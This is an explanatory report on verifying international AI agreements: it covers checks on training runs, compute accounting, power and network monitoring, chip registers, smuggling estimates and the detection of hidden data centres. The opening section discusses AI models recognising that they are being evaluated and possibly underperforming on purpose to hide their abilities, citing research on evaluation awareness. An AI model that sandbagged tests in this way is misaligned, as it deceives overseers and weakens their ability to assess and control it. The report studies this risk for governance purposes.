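A model can underperform selectively on tests only if it can tell that it is being tested, and models are getting better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Developers have released stronger models since.

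Models also mention, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. According to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes the two and cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that the awareness models express has limited effect on what they do. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. Awareness can therefore affect behaviour, but nobody has shown that it commonly leads models to hide abilities.

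A model that could solve 80% of a set of problems might solve only 30% when it detects that it is being tested. If it identified nine in ten of the problems as tests, it would score about 35%. If the testers made the problems look more like real work, so that it identified only half of them, it would score 55%. A gap like this between two equally difficult versions of a test would be a warning sign, although it is hard to be sure that the difficulty is equal.

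The testers could also compare the model's scores with its performance in real use, if the developer keeps records of it. This would work for programming, which people often ask models to do, but would help less with abilities that honest users rarely use, such as designing a weapon.

A model that recognises one artificial-looking test will probably recognise the next, so running more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. Testers can learn more by adding a method that fails for different reasons, such as training the model on a correct example or examining its internal activity.

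## Proposed checks on declared training runs and data centres

Tests can only cover the models a developer hands over. To find out whether there are others, inspectors would have to check what the developer's computers have been doing, and they would need much more access than the European and American laws provide.

Researchers have worked out how such checks might operate under a treaty. For example, the United States and China might agree to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP before it starts and to let inspectors monitor it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses a similar case, in which both countries can keep building more advanced models but each gets warning of what the other is doing. No such agreement exists, so the worked examples below use illustrative figures.

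### What inspectors would have to confirm

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The developer did the declared work in the way it described.
- The resulting model, and the data and code behind it, have the properties that the rules require.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
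- There are no hidden data centres that could be used for a violation.

"Large-scale" here means thousands of AI chips running for several months. If all four claims are true, no violation on that scale can have taken place.

A developer can honestly declare something that the rules forbid, so inspectors would have to check the model's properties separately. They would do this partly by testing the model, and they could miss abilities for the same reasons testers do now.

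Even if inspectors fully confirmed the first two claims, they would learn nothing about a second model the developer had trained in secret. A developer trying to cheat would pick whichever claim inspectors were worst at checking, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole system by its weakest part. If inspectors could catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of undeclared uses of known data centres, their chance of catching a cheat would be close to 30%. Finding hidden data centres takes other methods, such as tracing chips from the factory.

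### Repeating parts of a training run

The most direct way to confirm that a training run took place as declared is to repeat part of it. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. In partial re-execution, the developer gives inspectors a fingerprint of every checkpoint and records the code and data used in each segment between consecutive checkpoints. The inspectors pick some segments at random. For each, they start from the earlier checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether they arrive at the later one. The developer has to hand over the fingerprints before the inspectors choose, because otherwise it could prepare convincing records for the chosen segments alone.

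As an illustration, suppose a developer logs 10,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them. Inspectors who repeat 300 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100 false ones. The formula is approximately

1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the false share and k is the number of segments checked. The length of the run does not appear in it, so 300 checks would do equally well on a million segments if 1% were false. Smaller falsifications need more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, who rely on the same kind of sampling, calculate that 3,200 checks would catch a false share of 0.1% about 96% of the time.

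Repeating 300 of 10,000 segments takes 3% of the computing used in the original run, so for a run on 10,000 chips, inspectors would need about 300 similar chips for the length of the run. Baker and colleagues suggest using "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that the inspectors supply and operate while the developer controls what information leaves the room.

The repeated segment may not match the original exactly, because AI chips introduce small random differences into the arithmetic. Inspectors therefore have to allow for small mismatches, and a developer could try to hide a change among them. In some experiments, the random differences were small compared with those that cheating caused.

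A more serious problem is that a developer might forge a training history that passes the checks. It could join the records of two runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and checking 300 of 10,000 segments at random would have a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, or checking that each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. Inspectors could also require random starting weights and a random data order, which would defeat any forgery that relies on carefully arranged data. A random order isn't possible when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as often happens in reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments,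 and someone may find a way round them.

Nobody has settled how small a falsification inspectors should be able to detect in a training run. The IAEA can base that threshold on the amount of plutonium needed for one weapon, but there is no agreed figure for how much forbidden training data would be dangerous. A developer that wanted to hide such data might need to falsify far less than 1% of a run.

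### Accounting for the chips' time

To confirm that a known data centre did nothing else, inspectors would compare the work its chips could have done with the work declared for them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report their customers' computing:

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the work. As an illustration, take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. They would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate is uncertain by 5%, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP could go unexplained, which is enough to train the 100-billion-weight model in the first example. (Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with measurement error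 at large reprocessing plants.)

A hidden run of that size would be too small to break the hypothetical treaty, but a developer with two such data centres could combine the unexplained computing power from both into a run large enough to break it. In a single data centre with 100,000 chips, the same 5% would be enough for six runs at the threshold.

An uncertainty of 5% would also be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. In one of their proposals, inspectors count the hours that the chips were active instead of measuring utilisation directly. They then check whether the declared work would have filled those hours, assuming it ran at close to the highest achievable efficiency.

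In the illustration, suppose the inspectors believe that 40% is the best utilisation anyone can reach. An honest developer that managed only 35% would seem to have an eighth of its chip time unexplained. A dishonest developer that secretly reached 50% could finish the declared work in 80% of the year and use the remaining time for a hidden run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors could avoid the false alarm by assuming a lower utilisation, but this would leave more room for the hidden run.

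Compute accounting also relies on re-execution. Without it, a developer could hide a gap in its accounts by declaring work it never did, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice.

### Measuring power

Inspectors might reduce the uncertainty by measuring how much electricity the chips use. Every operation takes energy, so hidden work should increase the total. Inspectors could attach their own meters to the power supply instead of relying on readings from the developer's software.

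The energy used per operation varies a lot. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia A100 chips. Operations on high-precision numbers took about 13 times as much energy as those on numbers in the simplest format, and within a format the most demanding values took almost twice as much as the least demanding. A developer could do its declared work with undemanding values, let inspectors assume demanding ones, and use the energy it saved for undeclared work.

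Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could not rule out. They expressed it as a share of the work the chip could do in the same time at full speed in the declared number format.

| What inspectors know or assume, each row adding to the one above | Hidden work they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 116% |
| Its energy cost, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 34% |
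| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a language model the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was busy throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold one | 5.9% |

The top figure exceeds 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format. It is an upper bound, calculated as if the cheat had every advantage at once. In actual runs, the researchers hid work worth 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

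The lower figures are not yet achievable in practice because they require inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and no deployable method exists for measuring it independently. Without knowing the clock speed, inspectors who repeated the declared work would still have a bound of around 100%. Even 5.9% of the peak capacity of the 10,000 chips in the illustration would be nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. However, the researchers measured single chips and do not offer a bound for a whole data centre.

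A power sensor is better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, the chip regularly pauses to update the model's weights, and its power draw briefly drops. These drops don't occur during inference (running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions). For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

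They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after showing it the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest, which mixed small updates to part of the model with long stretches of inference, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

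In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98.2% accuracy using readings that the chips already report. Using these readings would save inspectors from installing millions of sensors. But as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the developer controls the software that reports them, and could replay old readings while the chip did something else.

Software that learns from examples of disguised training may miss a disguise it has never seen. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a monitor only on declared work and had it raise an alarm at anything else. Also tested on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more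 than 1,000 false alarms an hour. A real alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared, which might have nothing to do with AI.

This monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Inspectors set it up with two recordings of declared work, one to learn the normal pattern and one to set how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. In one experiment, the first recording contained a single kind of work and the second also contained idle time. The idle time looked so unusual that it pushed the alarm threshold too high, and the monitor missed all 188 bursts while raising no false alarms. A developer could cause the same failure by running a little training while inspectors made the recordings.

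If the monitor detected nothing, inspectors could not tell whether no training had taken place or the monitor had missed it. They could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that a monitor could detect ordinary training more than 99% of the time and still miss a better-hidden run.

Kimpson used a very small model, whereas frontier training runs spread across thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, applies a related method to the power use of a whole data centre, but tests it on simulated data.

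### Tapping and limiting the data links

A network tap copies the data that passes between computers, so that inspectors can compare a sample of it with the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but they are the hardest to build, because some of the links are proprietary and some are built into the same package as the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. They also say that how to confirm from such data that the chips did only the declared work is an unsolved problem.

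Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping only the lines between a data centre and the outside world. Their device would compute fingerprints of all the data entering or leaving and send inspectors only the fingerprints, while the developer kept the data. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and require the developer to enter the matching data into a secure computer, which would check it against the declared work.

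A developer could still carry out a hidden training run inside the building, but it would struggle to send the resulting model out over those lines. Guards and physical inspections would have to ensure that nobody connected another cable or carried the model out on a disk. The device was still a design in June 2026, and its designers expected that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two other groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps.

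Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler idea, making the links between groups of chips too slow for large-scale training. Copies of a model that train together constantly exchange corrections to the weights, while copies answering questions have little reason to communicate. On four chips in two machines, training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes, and generating images sent up to about 700 kilobytes. A limit of one megabyte a second would therefore allow the question answering and image generation but make the training impractically slow. They also tried a training method designed to communicate rarely, which cut the total traffic about a hundredfold, but its occasional bursts were still easy to spot.

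Limits like these would suit a data centre declared as inference-only. They would not help at one where the treaty allows declared training, because undeclared training would use the same fast links. They also would not stop a small run within one group of chips, and it is unclear how well they would work against reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because it is software running on the developer's machines. Amodo has built a version that enforces the limit with separate network processors.

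### Security features inside the chips

The chips could also keep the records themselves. A feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, listing the code and data used and the model produced. Another feature, Confidential Computing, is meant to let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights. Some AI chips already have versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

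Certificates from the chips would give inspectors the most complete view of what happened, if the certificates were trustworthy. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought that neither the current nor the next generation of chips was likely to be secure enough. Individual researchers with little money have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Inspectors may also distrust the company that designed or made the chip, and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

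Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get round all the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments are a start, but most used between one and four chips.

### Why a FLOP total does not fix a model's abilities

Even if inspectors confirmed that a training run had used the declared 2 × 10^25 FLOP, they would not know how capable the model was.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount required halved every year, hypothetically, then after three years a run just below the treaty's threshold would produce a model that had once needed eight times as much. The 6 × 10^24 FLOP that inspectors could not explain in the earlier illustration would by then be enough to train a model that had once needed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A margin of error that seemed harmless when governments signed the treaty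 could become a serious gap.

Baker and colleagues conclude that limits on computing probably cannot hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They think verification could instead help governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

Further training can also change a model a great deal using little compute, as training on a single worked example did in the auditing game. Even if a treaty counted later training, an addition that small would not noticeably change the model's total compute.

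Users can improve a model's performance by giving it more computation when they run it, for instance by letting it reason for longer. Daley points out that this can add capabilities without a new training run, so a treaty that counted only training would miss them.

A FLOP total is still useful as a warning. A large run needs many chips and a lot of power, so there can be evidence of it before the model is finished. But governments may also want rules about which models a company can use and for what purposes. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals are little help in checking compliance with such rules. It proposes recording evidence of every computation a model performs. Inspectors could learn much more from this, but the records would contain customers' conversations and the developer's most valuable secrets.

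### The 1963 test-ban talks

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that this conflict between assurance and secrecy could prevent an agreement even if the technology worked. The example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963, instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

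Each extra inspection would have given more assurance and more opportunity to spy. According to Daley, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation.

Technical evidence mattered, but both sides of the American debate could use it. A country might muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult the method was and what would happen to a country that was caught.

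Daley expects the same argument over AI. To check a declared training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory trains models. Future AI systems may infer even more from the stored records. A government that worries about this will hand over less information, which leaves the other side less certain. Sceptics on that side will demand a higher standard of proof, and inspectors will need more access to meet it. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

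Daley is right that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Mathematics can show that 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a 1% falsification, but governments have to decide whether 95% is enough and whether 6 × 10^24 unexplained FLOP is tolerable. A government that thinks a small lead in AI could be decisive will want much stricter checks than one that expects rivals to catch up quickly.

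The conflict between assurance and secrecy may be less severe than it was in 1963. An inspector walking around a Soviet military site would have seen things that had nothing to do with nuclear tests. A computer can compare a developer's records with its declaration and report only whether they match. *A system overview* describes a scheme in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Computers with no outside connection examine a random sample of the data and give inspectors an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The developer can see everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can check that nothing else has leaked. Inspectors could then examine 3,200 segments instead of 300 without learning many more secrets, whereas each additional visit in the Soviet Union would have revealed more.

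Daley also wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information, but regards it as unproven against a hostile state. Even a series of pass-or-fail results could show when a laboratory is busy, especially if an intelligence agency combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. The scheme requires people to guard the equipment and inspect the wiring, so foreign inspectors would probably still have to enter some sensitive buildings.

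False alarms would also make secrets harder to protect. A record that fails to match its fingerprint could be a sign of cheating, a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat blame the equipment. Inspectors would have to see more information to find the cause, so governments would need to agree in advance when they could ask for it. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary shutdowns.

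Governments could prepare by testing the methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process and recommends short rounds of testing that measure what each method detects, what confidential information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

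Inspectors need to discover a forbidden run before the developer has finished and copied the model, or their government gets no warning. Random checks of stored records could easily come too late. A power sensor might alert inspectors within seconds, but only if the chips are in a data centre they know about.

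## Looking for undeclared AI projects

How easily inspectors could find an AI project that appears in no declaration depends largely on its size.

### How large a secret project would be

Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the Californian and New York laws start to apply, in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. Its chips must together perform about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10^14, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips. If each takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws roughly 40 megawatts (MW).

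That power figure is realistic. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has as much computing power as 199,000 H100s, Nvidia chips about as fast as the one in the illustration. The site's computers use 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, not counting cooling.

A developer with more time needs fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how data centres of different sizes look from outside. The table combines these descriptions with the assumptions above.

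| Chips | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Typical cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 290 days | 29 days | Rows of cooling towers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | 290 days | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 79 years | 8 years | Ordinary air conditioning, with all the chips in one 12-metre container |

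A thousand chips in a building that looks like many others could exceed the hypothetical treaty's limit of 10^25 FLOP in under ten months.

Research into new training methods can be even smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing to develop. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable".

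A hidden team with eight chips could not get far alone. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would need far more chips to find out which of its ideas were worth using, and more still to train a leading model.

### A register of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

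Chips could be accounted for much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an American precedent, the Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check the buyers of exported military equipment before and after shipment.

Such a register would be hard to complete because companies have already sold millions of chips without one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The project in the illustration would need only 29,000 chips, or 0.14% of the total, so a register that was 99% complete could still miss enough chips for several such projects.

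Inspectors also can't locate the chips from the owner's name alone. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, though it was looking only for large centres.

### What smuggling reveals about sales records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

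Epoch AI based its estimate of chip smuggling on indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It guesses that these cases represent 25% of all smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were accurate, the total would be about 375,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80% and about 3 million at 10%. Epoch AI also lowers its estimate to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China.

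As a cross-check, it estimated how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many chips each sells. This gave about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods use some of the same cases.

Most of these chips are hidden from the United States, but the Chinese government may know about them and could declare them if it joined a treaty. If it left some out, American sales records might not reveal the omission, because they would show the chips going to another country.

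A gap in the records can also be a false alarm. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors would be more than enough for the run in the illustration. But they might be in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody counted, and Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none went to China.

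Such cases can take a long time to surface. American prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. Officials had put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Journalists found much of the other evidence of smuggling by talking to dealers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling.

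Forecasters have also estimated how many chips a government could hide from treaty inspectors. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has written a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China register their chips and inspect each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

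The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments were competent, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group has 80% confidence in that range, which equals about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. These are judgements about a situation that has never arisen, but even the low end is close to the 29,000 chips in the illustration.

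### Checking where chips are

Once a chip is on the register, inspectors have to make sure it stays where its owner says it is. They could visit, count the chips and leave cameras behind, which needs no new technology. The chip could also report its own location, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work explains. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and both researchers worked there.)

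A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A chip can delay its reply to seem further away than it is, but it cannot seem closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

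Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could use another computer in the right place to reply for the chip. MIRI says current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing so. Chips would also stop replying when owners switched them off or networks failed, so inspectors would need to investigate many chips that nobody had moved.

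Other valuable items are already labelled and traced, such as packages of prescription drugs in the United States, but nobody seems to have tested how often a chip location check would catch a government that was trying to cheat. The check could reveal within minutes that a chip had moved, but only if the chip was on the register. Many older chips have no suitable mechanism for checking their location.

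### Satellite images and electricity records

Governments can photograph a data centre from space without anyone's permission. Analysts look for its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. As Epoch AI explains, images taken over time also show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Construction often takes many months, so governments may get a warning before any training starts. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan inspections.

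Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that searches such images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed every one below that size, probably because of differences in cooling. In the United States, 43% of the largest commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Data centres below 10 MW mostly use the same cooling units as other businesses.

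This is the closest thing to a measured detection probability for any of these methods, but it comes from a single analysis of data centres that nobody was trying to hide. A government could conceal the building or its cooling, though infrared cameras might still pick up the heat, which is hard to mask completely. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody can rule it out with full confidence. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than the published research suggests.

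False alarms would be common in a wide search. Suppose a country has 50,000 large buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others. Analysts would have about 500 false leads to check. They could rule out many by looking up the owner or the building permit. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers do this in the United States, but a secretive government might not publish permits.

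Electricity records can help too. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to argue that the official growth figures were too high. An AI project may stand out in such records because AI chips often run day and night, while most commercial buildings use less power after hours. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. A 10 MW load is noticeable but not unusual, and a 0.1 MW load would be lost among millions of ordinary customers.

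To get electricity records, inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation or a source inside it. The records would also miss a data centre that generated its own power. Satellites and electricity records can therefore both miss the same small site.

### Intelligence and open sources

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit people inside a project. Arms control treaties have long relied on these agencies. From the first American–Soviet agreement on missiles in 1972 to New START, which expired in 2026, the treaties let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and banned interference with that monitoring.

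Even very secret projects have leaked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies, most of them motivated by ideology, passed on information about plutonium bomb design and uranium enrichment during the Manhattan Project.

A recent Chinese project also leaked, though much later than a treaty's inspectors would want. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that China spent six years trying to build its own version of ASML's machines. Thousands of engineers were involved, and some former ASML employees used false names inside the compound. People involved eventually described the project to reporters, but the team had already finished a prototype in early 2025, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*. Foreign governments may have known earlier. If the machine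 becomes good enough for mass production, it would also weaken the chip register, which depends on the small number of suppliers.

Analysts can learn a surprising amount from public documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published, some of which show it acquiring advanced American chips. Banks can also help. Wasil and colleagues describe an American case in which a bank's report of suspicious transactions led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million in an international bribery scheme.

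Such evidence is often ambiguous. A large purchase of chips through an obscure company might be the start of a secret project or an ordinary business deal. Analysts can badly misread the evidence when they already believe a weapon exists, as they did in Iraq. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), from a journal published by the CIA, argues that AI will make interpretation harder by spreading large amounts of false information, so agencies will depend more on human sources. It also expects AI to make technical surveillance cheaper, so the overall effect on the chance of finding a project is hard to predict.

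Scher thinks a secret AI project would be harder to find than secret weapons programmes were in the past, because only the chips and the data centre leave much physical trace. AI development leaves no particles that inspectors could collect by swabbing surfaces.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Someone who has worked on a secret project can describe details that satellite images don't show. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the most capable models, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence could frighten the researcher into silence.

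Inspectors could use lie detector results to choose whom to question further about undeclared AI projects, but not to accuse anyone. Scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires them for its staff. Suppose 100 of 20,000 researchers work on a secret project, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 80 people who were lying and 1,990 who were not.

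People may also come forward on their own, especially if they have something to gain. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

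A treaty organisation could not copy this directly, because a secret government project pays no fine that could fund a reward. Member states would have to provide the money. Someone who exposes their own government may also need to leave the country, and laws against employer retaliation would do little to protect them. Scher therefore proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

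Rewards and asylum can also encourage people to invent stories. Curveball, the informant who fabricated claims about mobile biological laboratories in Iraq, had come to Germany as an asylum seeker. Before acting on a whistleblower's claims, inspectors would want details they could check, such as an address or chip serial numbers.

The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance of exposure within the year is then 99% for a project with 5,000 people, 39% with 500, and 5% with 50. Assuming independence may overstate these chances, because a government that watches its staff closely can discourage all of them at once. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, partly so that employees can speak to inspectors even if their government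 blocks other ways of reaching them.

### Signs of secret work at declared sites

Scher's catalogue lists 28 possible mechanisms for enforcing a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Eight concern covert projects, including whistleblowing, intelligence, interviews and sting operations, in which investigators might pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Another of the eight is an international search warrant, which might need approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. A warrant might be easier to use than a challenge inspection, but inspectors would still need to know which building to search.

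Most of the other mechanisms apply to known companies and chips, but some could expose secret work indirectly. A team might develop a new training method on a small hidden cluster and then need a large, monitored data centre to make full use of it. Inspectors who reviewed the code there could ask where an unfamiliar method had come from. They could also ask why a declared model was much better than its declared training seemed to explain.

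Neither sign would prove that a hidden project exists. Companies make honest discoveries, and researchers still cannot predict a model's abilities well from the computing power and data used to train it. The approach would also miss a hidden project that trains and runs its models entirely on its own chips, because nothing unusual would appear at the declared sites. The laboratory tests on North Korea's plutonium had the same limitation.

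Inspectors also need to make sure that declared data centres contain no undeclared rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the building against its design plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They add that companies supplying other specialised equipment could reveal undeclared data centres. Inspectors could then compare these companies' sales records with the chip register.

### How long a search could keep working

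The case for optimism is strongest for large undeclared projects. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. If the two countries also controlled the chip factories, a hidden project would struggle to get new chips while declared projects kept growing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a government hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage from them. A ban would also deter many of the people and investors a secret project needs. Scher informally guesses that effort on forbidden research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

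Pessimists expect a dangerous project to need fewer chips every year. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 3,600 in two years and 450 in four. Those 450 chips would use about 0.6 MW, and the building housing them would be no more conspicuous in satellite images than a supermarket.

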